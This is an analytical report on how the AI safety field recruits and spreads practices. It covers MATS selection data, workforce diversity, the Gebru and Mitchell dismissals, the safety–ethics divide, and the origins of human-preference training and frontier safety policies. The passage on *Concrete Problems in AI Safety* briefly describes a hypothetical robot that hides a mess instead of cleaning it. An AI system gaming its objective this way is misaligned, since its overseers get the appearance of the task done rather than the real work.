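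Johannes Treutlein took most of these later steps. He joined MATS in the summer of 2022, mentored by Evan Hubinger, who was then at a non-profit research institute. They wrote a paper together, and Treutlein went on to a doctorate at Berkeley. Since 2024 he has worked at Anthropic, where Hubinger had also moved. His work there is alignment stress-testing, which means looking for ways that methods for getting AI systems to act as people intend could fail. Treutlein credits MATS with matching him to Hubinger, whose projects he thinks would otherwise have been harder to join. His account appears in MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, a recruiting page that naturally features successful alumni. He doesn't say there whether Hubinger recommended him for the job.

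### The study of AI safety's epistemic culture

Ahmed began studying the community at Princeton University in 2022. In 2024 she published *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* with Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang. They asked how social, intellectual and organisational practices had built the community and kept it going.

An epistemic culture is the set of habits and standards by which a group produces knowledge and decides what to believe. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina developed the idea by comparing particle physicists with molecular biologists, who work and settle disputes very differently. Ahmed and colleagues argued that effective altruists, people concerned with existential risk and others with related interests had merged into one "AI safety epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

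Their approach was ethnographic in a broad sense, since they described a group through its practices and the material it produces. They started with the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker that Bankman-Fried financed until his cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt in November 2022. Its grants gave them a list of organisations, people and projects in the field. They also looked early on at 80,000 Hours and its job board. The announcement of a talk at Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, lists the four kinds of activity that they went on to analyse:

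- Online community-building, through forums and careers advice, brings people in and suggests which problems deserve their time.
- Forecasting turns opinions about when powerful AI will arrive, or how dangerous it will be, into numbers that people can compare and act on.
- Research papers turn the community's worries into technical problems on which a newcomer can work.
- Prize competitions pay people to answer questions that members of the community have chosen.

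Ahmed and colleagues contend that these activities reinforce one another. For example, a forecast that powerful AI is only a few years away might persuade a student to change career. The student finds a research question on a forum and wins a prize for a first attempt at answering it, and forecasters use the resulting paper in their next forecast.

A mistaken forecast could survive if the people best placed to correct it had joined the field because they believed it. But in September 2022 the Future Fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly change its own estimates of AI risk, though it collapsed before it could award the money.

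A study like this can show that a recruitment route exists, how its parts fit together, what newcomers read and which jobs they see. It can't show what share of a company's safety staff came by that route, because the researchers started from the community's own funder and careers site. They could easily miss someone who went from an ordinary machine learning doctorate to a safety job at Google. The study also can't show that the community changed anyone's mind, since people may have joined because they already agreed. A better test of the community's reach would take a random sample of safety staff at each company and ask how they first heard of the field and who recommended them.

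Ahmed and the same colleagues also interviewed people who work on alignment. Her talk at the University of California, Santa Cruz, advertised in the Science & Justice Research Center's *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself* (2025), included preliminary findings. The talk's full title includes the phrase "the rise of epistemic monoculture", but she described a more mixed group of interviewees to Overthink. Most were very earnest, and not all of them identified as effective altruists or believed in longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. She had also met people who wore effective altruist merchandise but said they just liked the community. People can therefore belong to the network without holding its best-known beliefs, so a count of staff with community ties would overstate how many think alike.

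The safety community gave the published study little direct response. A LessWrong post sharing its abstract and introduction received three comments, none of which disputed the findings. One reader found the introduction hard to get through and couldn't identify the main point. The poster replied that they hadn't written the paper, and the other comment was about formatting.

Members wrote more about the underlying worry when they raised it themselves. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* warns that people in reading groups may skim the texts and accept the conclusions without understanding the arguments, even when they notice their own confusion. The post also considers the defence that people might do useful work without having reasoned through the whole case themselves. This is plausible for someone running experiments that a colleague designed, but less so for someone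 who decides which experiments a safety team should run.

### MATS, the later and larger form

MATS, now short for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, combined training with a mentor's referral in one programme, and grew mostly after 2022. Fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks on a research project with a mentor and can then apply for another 6 to 12 months of funding. In 2026, MATS moved to three cohorts a year, and the latest ran from 28 September to 4 December. Fellows received $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals, travel and $8,000 a month for computing.

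MATS mentors include staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so people from rival companies train members of the same cohort. Under DiMaggio and Powell's theory, this is a likely source of shared professional norms. The programme also supplies staff to organisations that test the companies' models, such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute.

By mid-2026, more than 527 people had trained through MATS, and 80% of alumni were working in AI alignment, transparency or security. If the 80% applies to everyone who trained, that is about 420 people, roughly as many as worked in the whole field a few years earlier. MATS lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta among the employers that have hired alumni. The list doesn't include xAI, but it isn't meant to be complete.

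MATS doesn't report how many alumni joined each company, so the share who went to each leading developer is unknown. Its 2025 alumni survey has a "frontier lab" column, with figures from 50% to 100% depending on the cohort. This can't be the share employed by the leading developers, because in one cohort 94% of respondents counted as working at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier lab. Of the 123 alumni who replied to the survey, 32 credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. Successful alumni were probably more likely to reply.

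*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* covers people who finished the safety programme before the winter of 2023–24. Three of them said they were working on AI capabilities. Two of the three were at Anthropic, one on the pretraining team and the other on both alignment and pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Their jobs show, though only in two cases, that a company can recruit through a safety programme and put the recruits to other work.

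Getting into MATS has become hard. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts 878 completed applications for the seventh cohort and 2,210 for the tenth, in summer 2026. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives a selection rate of 5.7% for the tenth cohort, or 126 offers from 2,203 applicants after removing duplicates. A language model screened the applications and scored those that passed, and 804 applicants reached mentor review. Mentors ranked 189 as people they might take, and the 63 of them who didn't receive offers went on a waiting list.

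### Recommendation or screening for belief

Employers have a good practical reason to prefer people their colleagues know. In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and summarised the results in MATS's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*. Organisations had plenty of junior applicants but too few senior researchers to supervise them, so they looked for people who could work with little help. They most trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or the word of a trusted colleague who had worked with them. They learned little from ordinary academic references, since professors tend to praise all their students.

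Relying on the word of a known referee can also save time, which matters to employers who expect dangerous AI soon. Trust matters too at a company where researchers handle confidential models. These arguments were probably even stronger before 2022, when few people outside the community could judge the quality of safety research.

Impersonal selection methods haven't predicted performance very well either. MATS (2026) found that a standard online coding test predicted who got into the programme but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. Everything in the applications together explained 8% to 34% of the variation in those ratings, depending on the cohort. Both results probably understate the value of applications, because the applicants who did worst weren't admitted and so were never rated. Still, an employer with only a CV and a test score would be largely guessing.

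The argument against recruiting this way is that a recommendation may reflect a candidate's opinions as well as their ability. MATS has unusually direct evidence on this. Applicants in summer 2026 ranked a set of AI risks, and MATS scored each ranking from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference order. Its *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* compares those scores with mentors' choices, and its *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* does the same for referees.

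| Applicants to MATS, summer 2026 | Number | Share ranked by a mentor |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth who agreed least with the reference order | 449 | 3.8% |
| Fifth who agreed most | 423 | 15.1% |
| With a referee from an AI safety organisation | 250 | 19.6% |
| Without one | 1,953 | 7.2% |
| All applicants | 2,203 | 8.6% |

The applicants who agreed most with the reference order were four times as likely to be on a mentor's list as those who agreed least. This doesn't prove that mentors chose people for their opinions, because someone who has studied AI safety carefully may both know the usual order of risks and be a better researcher. Much of the gap arose before mentors saw the applications, because low scorers were less likely to reach that stage. About 17 people in the bottom fifth still made a mentor's list, so agreement was not a strict requirement.

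But familiarity with the field is not a complete explanation. The number of kinds of safety activity an applicant had tried, such as courses and research programmes, barely predicted whether a mentor chose them. MATS also wants to know whether applicants are working on safety "for the right reasons", and its analysis recommends keeping the risk-ranking question because it screens applicants effectively with little effort. At least part of the selection for shared belief is therefore deliberate.

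The advantage of having a safety referee is smaller than it looks, because the group without one includes 412 people who had no classified referees, nearly all of whom had dropped out or failed at an early stage. Leaving them out raises that group's selection rate from 7.2% to 8.9%, which means applicants with a safety referee were slightly more than twice as likely to be selected. About three-quarters of the people whom mentors ranked had no safety referee. In the one earlier cohort with suitable data, having a safety referee also predicted better ratings from mentors, but only modestly, and other parts of the application accounted for most of the link. A safety referee was therefore a clearer predictor of selection than of later performance.

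Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, has defended some selection for belief. In a forum discussion, Kidd argued that leaders and people who work independently benefit greatly from "deep mission alignment", while many jobs in finance, law or human resources don't need it. This is reasonable, because a researcher who chooses their own problems should care about the ones the organisation exists to solve. But leaders and people who work independently also have the most influence over what counts as a serious risk, so under Kidd's rule organisations would screen most strictly for shared belief in the jobs where a dissenting view would have the most effect.

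Caring whether AI harms people is close to a requirement for safety work, but safety research itself should help settle which harm is most likely. MATS's score comes closer to measuring agreement about the likeliest harm than concern about harm in general. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), critics have argued that the field's ties to effective altruism and related movements made it ideologically uniform and shut out other voices. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* raises a similar concern. The MATS figures make that criticism more plausible, but they describe one fellowship in 2026, after the field had grown a great deal, so they are weak evidence about whom OpenAI or DeepMind hired in 2018.

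MATS could learn more by holding a lottery among applicants close to the cut-off, including some who disagree with its ranking of risks, and asking outside researchers to judge everyone's later work without knowing who wrote it. If those who disagreed did equally well, the risk-ranking question would be keeping good people out of the field. Companies could also reduce the harm from shared assumptions without changing whom they hire. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that researchers commission at least one independent, hostile attempt to replicate any major safety claim. This would help most if the people attempting the replication had entered the field by a different route.

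The community's influence also depends on which safety jobs its members fill. Teichman's interviews suggest that the leading developers separate research on new safety methods from building those methods into products. They fill the product jobs largely from their existing engineering staff, who know the company's systems and often have years of industry experience. So the community may have had a large say in which dangers the companies studied, while people hired through the ordinary technology labour market did much of the work on the models that customers used.

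## Demographic and disciplinary gaps in the workforce, from 2018

While the safety community recruited people who feared a future catastrophe, other critics objected to the makeup of AI companies' workforces. Few of the people who built the systems were women, very few were Black, and most had technical degrees. The critics thought such teams would overlook faults that mainly harmed people unlike themselves.

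### The figures in *Discriminating Systems*

The AI Now Institute, then a research centre at New York University, published the best-known version of this criticism, *Discriminating Systems* (West, Whittaker and Crawford, 2019). The report's figures come from several sources and don't all cover the same kind of worker.

| Figure | Whom it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Women: 10% at Google, 15% at Facebook | AI research staff | WIRED article of 2018, from company websites |
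| Women: 18% | Authors at 21 leading AI conferences | Element AI, a Canadian company, 2019 |
| Women: under 20% | AI professors | AI Index, 2018 |
| Black workers: 2.5% at Google, 4% at Facebook, 4% at Microsoft | Staff of all kinds | The companies' own reports |

The figures for Black workers include people in sales and administration, so they are a poor guide to who worked on AI. The figures for women at Google and Facebook are more specific, but they come from websites, which may leave out many researchers.

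West and colleagues rejected a higher estimate from the World Economic Forum, based on LinkedIn profiles, that women made up 22% of AI workers. They objected that it relied on people describing their own skills accurately and on guessing sex from first names. These objections are fair, but the estimate is close to the 23% that Akcigit and colleagues later found in payroll records for AI researchers across industry. Google and Facebook may have had unusually few women, or the people listed on their websites may have been unrepresentative.

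Apple, Facebook and Google released their first diversity reports only in 2014, after years of legal battles to keep such data private. Companies had to give the US government a breakdown of their staff by race, sex and job category, but they rarely published it. In their own reports, they could choose the definitions. Google's published analysis of equal pay, for example, covered only job categories with at least 30 employees, including at least five men and five women. That left out 11% of its staff, including everyone above vice-president, a highly paid group made up mostly of men.

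### Whether a uniform workforce builds biased systems

West and colleagues argued that discrimination at work and bias in products were two forms of the same problem, and that each made the other worse. One of their main examples was an experimental Amazon tool that ranked job applicants. The company's past hiring decisions were the training data, so the workforce directly affected the product, which began to mark down CVs that contained the word "women's" or named certain women's colleges. Engineers tried to correct this but couldn't guarantee that the tool would be fair, so Amazon abandoned it.

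Some of the other examples fit the argument less well. Only 7% of the images in Labeled Faces in the Wild, a popular collection of more than 15,000 photographs for training face recognition, showed Black people. The photographs came from news coverage in the early 2000s, which mostly featured white men. A Black engineer who collected the same photographs would have ended up with the same imbalance, but might have noticed it sooner.

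Bo Cowgill and colleagues tested the argument more directly in a 2020 experiment. About 400 engineers each built an algorithm to predict people's mathematical ability, and the researchers varied the data, incentives and advice the engineers received. Most of the bias came from the training data. Algorithms by women and minority engineers were no less biased than the others. But engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, so averaging predictions across groups improved accuracy.

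This suggests that a mixed team can help even if none of its members is individually less biased. The experiment didn't cover who decides which faults to look for, and a team's make-up may matter more in that decision. Joy Buolamwini, a Black researcher at MIT, began studying face-analysis software after it failed to detect her face. In 2018 she and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' products, as the companies could have done before selling them, and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

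### The dismissals of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

Google hired Gebru in 2018, and she led its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, the team's founder. She had co-founded Black in AI, a network for Black researchers, after counting six Black people, including herself, at a leading AI conference that she recalled had 8,500 attendees. Her views were unusual for Google, but she had conventional training. She earned her doctorate at Stanford under Fei-Fei Li, who also supervised Andrej Karpathy of OpenAI.

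In 2020 Gebru, Mitchell and several co-authors wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about large language models, the technology that later powered ChatGPT. They warned that training these models used a great deal of energy, that the training text was too vast for anyone to check properly for bias, and that readers would mistake fluent writing for understanding. That November, a Google manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names.

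Gebru asked who had objected and why, and wrote that if Google didn't meet her conditions, she would arrange a date to leave. She also emailed an internal group for women in AI research, telling colleagues that their work on diversity was achieving nothing and that they should stop. In early December, Google told her it was accepting her resignation immediately and that parts of the email were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

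Jeff Dean, who ran AI research at Google, told staff that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before its deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks. He also thought it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru's supporters replied that Google didn't normally apply its rules this way. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest. The paper passed peer review and appeared at a conference in March 2021.

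Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021. It accused her of breaking its code of conduct and security rules by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. According to press reports, she had used a script to search her messages for evidence that Google had treated Gebru unfairly. Google also changed its procedures for senior departures and put Marian Croak, a Black engineer and vice-president, in charge of its responsible AI work.

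Few employers would accept an ultimatum from a manager who had just told colleagues to stop part of their work, and most would investigate someone who copied confidential files. But both disputes began with a paper that criticised a technology central to Google's business. There is no public case of a researcher with conventional views behaving the same way that would allow a fair comparison.

Before the dispute, Gebru and Mitchell had considerable influence at Google. With colleagues, they had proposed model cards, short documents that describe what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. Leading AI developers still publish such documents. Gebru and Mitchell could improve how Google documented its models, but they lost their jobs after questioning whether it should build such large ones. Whatever the merits of the dismissals, this was attrition in Schneider's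 terms, because two of the company's most prominent internal critics left.

### Present harms and catastrophic risk

Gebru later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies AI outside the large companies. The dismissals deepened a long-standing division between researchers on AI ethics, who mostly study present harms, and researchers on AI safety, many of whom study catastrophes that more capable systems could cause. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the ethics side to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science, and the safety side to Bostrom, Yudkowsky and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

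Safety and ethics researchers often diagnose the same failure differently. Suppose a bank's model refuses loans to people in poor districts who would have repaid them. A safety researcher might look for a badly specified objective, such as one that penalizes defaults but not turning away good customers. An ethics researcher might ask why the bank's records reflect decades of discrimination, and whether the people it refused had any say in the system.

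Ethics researchers argue that safety work diverts limited talent, money and public attention to speculative disasters, which delays help for people whom AI already harms, many of them from marginalised groups. Gebru made a version of this argument against effective altruism in WIRED in 2022. The usual reply is that a catastrophe would harm those groups too, and that very few people were working to prevent one. How much the two causes compete is an empirical question. A donor who cares only about human extinction would probably not have funded research on loan decisions anyway, but a company with one budget for responsible AI has to choose between the two causes.

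Safety researchers and engineers complain that calls for justice or inclusion are often too general to build into a model. This is true of many statements of principle, but much less true of Buolamwini and Gebru's tests, which gave companies an exact error rate to reduce.

Both sides want to understand why a model produced a particular answer, and both want people to be able to supervise automated decisions. Roytburg and Miller also cite the broad support in 2023 for a moratorium on AI research as common ground. However, the *Stochastic Parrots* authors publicly criticised that year's best-known open letter calling for a pause, because they thought it dwelt on hypothetical dangers and neglected existing ones.

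### How seldom the two groups write together

To measure the division between safety and ethics research, Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keyword lists, and then a language model, to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. They counted a paper as entirely safety or entirely ethics if it matched keywords from only one list, and 9.5% of papers matched both. They scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers together, and studied the network of 4,564 authors who had written at least two papers.

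Of the links between co-authors, 83.1% joined two people on the same side, either safety or ethics. Based on the separate figures for each side (73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics), about 51% of links would have been within a side if each side had kept the same number of links but chosen co-authors at random. Links between safety and ethics were therefore about a third as common as expected by chance.

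Part of that result comes from the method, because every joint paper counts towards the scores of all its authors, so people who write together tend to end up on the same side. Roytburg and Miller compared their network with versions in which they shuffled the authors' labels, but shuffling removes this effect only from the comparison versions, so the real figure still includes it. A better test would label each author using only the papers they wrote without the co-author in question.

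The headline figure also doesn't show that 51% of the 4,564 authors had a mixed record, meaning they had worked on both subjects. Someone who had written only on one subject can't have shared a paper with someone who had written only on the other, because that paper would have given at least one of them a mixed record. Every co-authorship link between the two groups must therefore involve someone with a mixed record, whom the calculation appears to have assigned to one group.

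Roytburg and Miller also concluded that contact between safety and ethics researchers depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains between the two groups. But shuffling the safety and ethics labels only lowered this figure to 52.9%, so most of the concentration is a feature of the network in general. They found a clearer difference in how far apart the groups were, with chains of up to five links connecting 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with an expected 21.5%.

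A more serious problem is how broadly Roytburg and Miller defined safety. *Whose Safety?* (2026) compares its own classification with theirs for 4,317 of the papers. The two agree on 81.1% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller called ethics, but on only 27.3% of those they called safety. *Whose Safety?* puts another 31.0% of the safety papers under reliability, which includes work on making models handle unusual inputs, and 32.1% under general machine learning. The broad definition was deliberate, so this isn't simply an error, but it means that their "safety" authors include many engineers with no particular interest in catastrophic risk.

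Their study is therefore reasonable evidence that people who study fairness rarely write papers with people who do technical work on robustness and safety. It is much weaker evidence about the division between Gebru's allies and the effective altruists. It also leaves out preprints and company reports, where safety teams publish much of their work, and it doesn't separate authors by employer.

### What companies disclose about their staff

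Since 2019, companies have stopped publishing much of the data that West and colleagues used. Facebook reported that 4% of its staff were Black in 2018, and Meta reported 4.9% in 2022. By November 2025, Meta, Google and Microsoft had stopped publishing workforce diversity data, according to WIRED. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI never published a comparable series of annual reports. Public data are therefore not good enough to judge whether the leading AI developers now employ a larger share of women or Black researchers than in 2019.

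Companies disclose more when they sell shares to the public, but US securities rules require them to report headcount, not a breakdown by sex or race. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to the filing figures in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. At least 82% of the September staff had therefore joined in the previous 21 months. At a company growing this quickly, the make-up of the workforce depends far more on recent hiring than on the original team.

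Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes the expertise intended for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect a majority of the company's directors. The fields are AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The list does not include discrimination or civil rights, although a trustee with a public policy background could know a great deal about them.

The Anthropic Institute, part of the company, has published more about staff seniority. Junior people fell from 27% to 9% of technical hires, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, and from 21% to 14% of staff in technical departments since early 2025. About a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they were hiring less because of AI. The shift toward senior staff could slow any change in the demographic mix, because payroll records show that women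 hold a smaller share of the best-paid AI research jobs in industry than of all such jobs. This is conjecture, because senior recruits to Anthropic may differ from well-paid researchers elsewhere.

People Matters' *Anthropic’s junior tech hires drop from 27% to 9%* quotes the Institute's finding that managers now assess applicants more on "judgment and commitment" and less on specialised skills that AI can supply. This may help good philosophers who can't write much code. It may also make hiring more subjective, because interviewers can test coding skill but may mistake an applicant's agreement with them for good judgement.

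### The professors who joined in 2026

AI companies recruited economists, philosophers, mathematicians and physicists from universities in 2026. The Atlantic counted at least 22 professors from leading US universities who had left or taken leave. Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two* reports that about 15 AI professors a year left North American universities between 2004 and 2018, roughly three in ten of them to found start-ups. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because The Atlantic included people on leave and didn't limit its count to AI professors.

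These companies already had researchers from outside computer science. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, has a doctorate in physics from Harvard and has been a professor at Johns Hopkins since 2012, according to Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders*. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, who had taught at Oxford, joined DeepMind in 2017. Amanda Askell, who has a doctorate in philosophy from New York University, works on Claude's character at Anthropic. Ronnie Chatterji, a Duke professor with a doctorate from Berkeley, became OpenAI's first chief economist in 2024.

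These examples suggest that companies widened the range of disciplines they hired from while still recruiting from famous universities, but a few well-known people are not a representative sample. The Atlantic's total doesn't show whether the pattern holds either, because it counts only professors at leading universities and would be the same if companies had also hired hundreds of people from less prestigious ones. A proper test would compare the universities of everyone a company hired from outside computer science with those of its computer scientists.

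The 22 professors are also few compared with the companies' growth. Even if all of them had joined Anthropic, they would have made up about 0.5% of its net growth of roughly 4,360 people in the 21 months to September 2026. Any effect on the range of views inside the companies would have to come from the professors' influence.

The economists' experience helps show that influence, because their findings can be awkward for an employer. The companies have promised to help society study and adapt to AI's economic effects while many Americans fear for their jobs. In Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*, Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research team for a time, argues that the kind of internal data companies share is less useful for predicting job losses than outsiders may assume. An economist who joins a company for access to data may therefore gain less than expected.

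Tom Cunningham, another economist, left OpenAI in 2025. According to WIRED, his parting message to colleagues described a tension between rigorous analysis and advocating for the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects but, as a maker of the technology, also had to take responsibility for outcomes. This dispute was milder than the one at Google, and nobody was dismissed, but it raises the same doubt about whether a company will publish research that makes its own product look harmful.

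Professors on leave risk less than Gebru did by disagreeing with the company, because they can return to a university. Part-time university posts offer similar protection. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta often let established academics keep such posts before ChatGPT's release, according to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025). Some professors told Fortune that these arrangements are as common as ever, but Bari of New York University thinks competition for talent has made them rarer. If Bari is right, more new recruits will have to give up the university posts that would have made it easier to dissent.

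## How safety practices moved between companies with their staff, 2021–2025

Public records of two safety practices are detailed enough to test whether AI developers learn from the people they hire. One is training models on people's ratings of their output, which made chatbots like ChatGPT usable. The other is the frontier safety policy, a company's published rules linking dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. In both cases, the same few people worked at several companies. But companies could also have learned about both practices by reading about them, without hiring anyone.

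### Training on human preferences

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used an imaginary cleaning robot to explain how AI systems could go wrong. The robot might knock over a vase because going around it takes longer, or cover a mess instead of cleaning it up. One of the five problems it describes is that people can't check everything a system does. For example, the robot should ask before throwing out a stray phone, but it can't ask about every object.

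A year later, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) tested a way to train programs with little human checking. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and learns which ones earn a high numerical reward. This works well for games with a score, but a formula that rewards a good backflip is hard to write. The researchers therefore had contractors watch pairs of one- to two-second clips and choose the better one. A separate neural network, the reward model, learned to predict those choices. The program then trained to earn a high score from the reward model while contractors compared new clips.

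The reward model gives each clip a total reward, r, and converts the difference between two totals into a probability that a person will prefer clip A to clip B:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

If clip A has a total of 2 and clip B a total of 1, the model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. When contractors choose B more often than predicted, training narrows the gap between the totals or reverses it.

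Contractors gave feedback on less than 1% of the program's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Other researchers had already trained programs on human comparisons in simpler settings, and Christiano and colleagues described their main contribution as making the approach work with deep learning. The basic idea was therefore public before any of them changed employer.

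Several of these researchers kept working on training AI with human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) cites a 2018 paper on Atari games by Leike, Legg, Amodei and others, and a 2020 paper by Amodei, Christiano and others that used human feedback to train a model to summarise text. To train a chatbot, people compare two written answers instead of two video clips.

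### Where the ten authors worked

The 2016 and 2017 papers had ten authors between them. The years in the table show when someone joined an employer.

| Author | Paper | Employer given on the paper | Later employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Both | Google Brain (2016), OpenAI (2017) | Anthropic (2021) |
| Paul Christiano | Both | UC Berkeley (2016), OpenAI (2017) | Alignment Research Center (2021), US AI Safety Institute (2024) |
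| Chris Olah | 2016 | Google Brain | OpenAI, Anthropic (2021) |
| John Schulman | 2016 | OpenAI | Anthropic (2024), Thinking Machines Lab (2025) |
| Jacob Steinhardt | 2016 | Stanford | UC Berkeley, Transluce (2024) |
| Dan Mané | 2016 | Google Brain | Unconfirmed |
| Jan Leike | 2017 | DeepMind | OpenAI (2021), Anthropic (2024) |
| Tom Brown | 2017 | None | OpenAI, Anthropic (2021) |
| Miljan Martic | 2017 | DeepMind | Unconfirmed |
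| Shane Legg | 2017 | DeepMind | Still at Google DeepMind in 2025 |

The two papers had ten authors between them. At least six of the ten worked at OpenAI at some point. Five worked at Anthropic, all after working at OpenAI. None of the confirmed careers includes Meta or xAI. Because these researchers wrote famous papers, their careers are weak evidence of how often ordinary safety researchers move.

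The 2017 paper was a joint project between OpenAI and DeepMind, so both companies knew the method before any of its authors moved between them. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the 2018 Atari paper while at OpenAI, joined DeepMind in 2019 and was a senior author of its 2022 paper on Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human preferences. His move looks more like learning by hiring, but DeepMind probably didn't depend on him to learn the method, because it already employed Legg and several other people who had worked on it.

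### The founding of Anthropic

Anthropic is the clearest case of staff taking safety practices with them to a new company. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela its vice-president of safety and policy. According to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021), at least nine other OpenAI employees joined them at Anthropic. Contrary Research lists six of those former colleagues as co-founders: Benjamin Mann, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Chris Olah.

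Dario Amodei left OpenAI because he wanted to build a more trusted model, according to Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). Two of the main donors to AI safety research backed Anthropic's first large investment round, of $124 million, which Jaan Tallinn led and Dustin Moskovitz joined. Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021) put the sum at 6.5 times the average for a start-up at that stage.

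The founders also brought knowledge of how to build large models. Both Amodeis had worked on GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time, and NeuronFeed's *Tom Brown* describes Brown as GPT-3's lead engineer. In March 2022 OpenAI described InstructGPT, a model trained on human preferences, and a month later Anthropic published a paper on a chatbot trained with the same method. Christiano, Leike and Schulman co-wrote the OpenAI paper, and Brown, Olah and Dario Amodei co-wrote Anthropic's.

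This fits the earlier research on semiconductor engineers, which found that knowledge transfers more easily to firms less bound to their own past research. As a new company, Anthropic had no past research, so its founding can't show how far a few recruits could change an established company.

Meta adopted preference training without hiring any of the ten authors, as far as their careers are known. It used the method for Llama 2, released in July 2023, and some of its training data came from comparisons that OpenAI and Anthropic had published. Papers and public data were therefore enough to adopt the method, though Meta released its model more than a year after the other two companies described theirs. The lack of such hires may explain some of that delay, but Meta may also have had less incentive before ChatGPT's success in late 2022 gave every developer a commercial reason to use the method.

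xAI did have a direct connection. Tobias Pohlen, another author of the 2018 Atari paper, left DeepMind and helped found xAI in 2023.

### How the frontier safety policy began

The second practice, testing models for dangerous abilities, began largely outside the companies. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. Beth Barnes, who had also worked at OpenAI, led its evaluation team, ARC Evals, which tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before OpenAI released it in March 2023. The team became a separate organisation, METR, that December.

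Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, began a leave of absence on 8 March 2023 to help ARC and others write AI safety standards that major developers would be likely to accept. He had good access to OpenAI, having served on its board, and to Anthropic, whose president, Daniela Amodei, is his wife.

Staff at the companies were working on similar ideas. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., May 2023) proposed testing models for dangerous capabilities such as cyberattacks and weapons design. It recommended that companies delay or pause training if the results were sufficiently worrying. Its 21 authors included ten at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI, one at Anthropic and Christiano at ARC.

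Anthropic published the first full policy on 19 September 2023. A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) listed five components that such a policy should have:

- Limits: which test results would show that it is unsafe to keep making models more capable.
- Protections: which safeguards the company needs to contain the risk.
- Evaluation: how it will catch early warning signs.
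- Response: whether it will pause if it can't improve its safeguards quickly enough.
- Accountability: how outsiders can check that it is keeping its commitments.

METR credited Christiano with much of the content and design, and thanked Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with the wording. It had been consulting with several parties, so the order of publication doesn't show who thought of what.

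OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 and Google DeepMind on 17 May 2024. Anthropic (2026) counts this as a success for its "race to the top", in which a company tries to make rivals improve by going first, and says both companies adopted broadly similar policies within a few months. That is fair for OpenAI, which took three months, but less so for Google DeepMind, which took eight. Anthropic also has an interest in taking the credit.

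### What the first three policies required

All three policies combined capability thresholds, evaluations and required safeguards. For example, a company might set a threshold at the ability to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. It would test each new model for signs of that ability. If a model reached the threshold, the company would have to protect the model better against theft and have reliable ways to block dangerous requests before releasing it.

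The policies differed in how much they bound the company.

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | AI Safety Levels, each with its own set of safeguards | Low, medium, high or critical risk in four categories | Critical Capability Levels in four areas |
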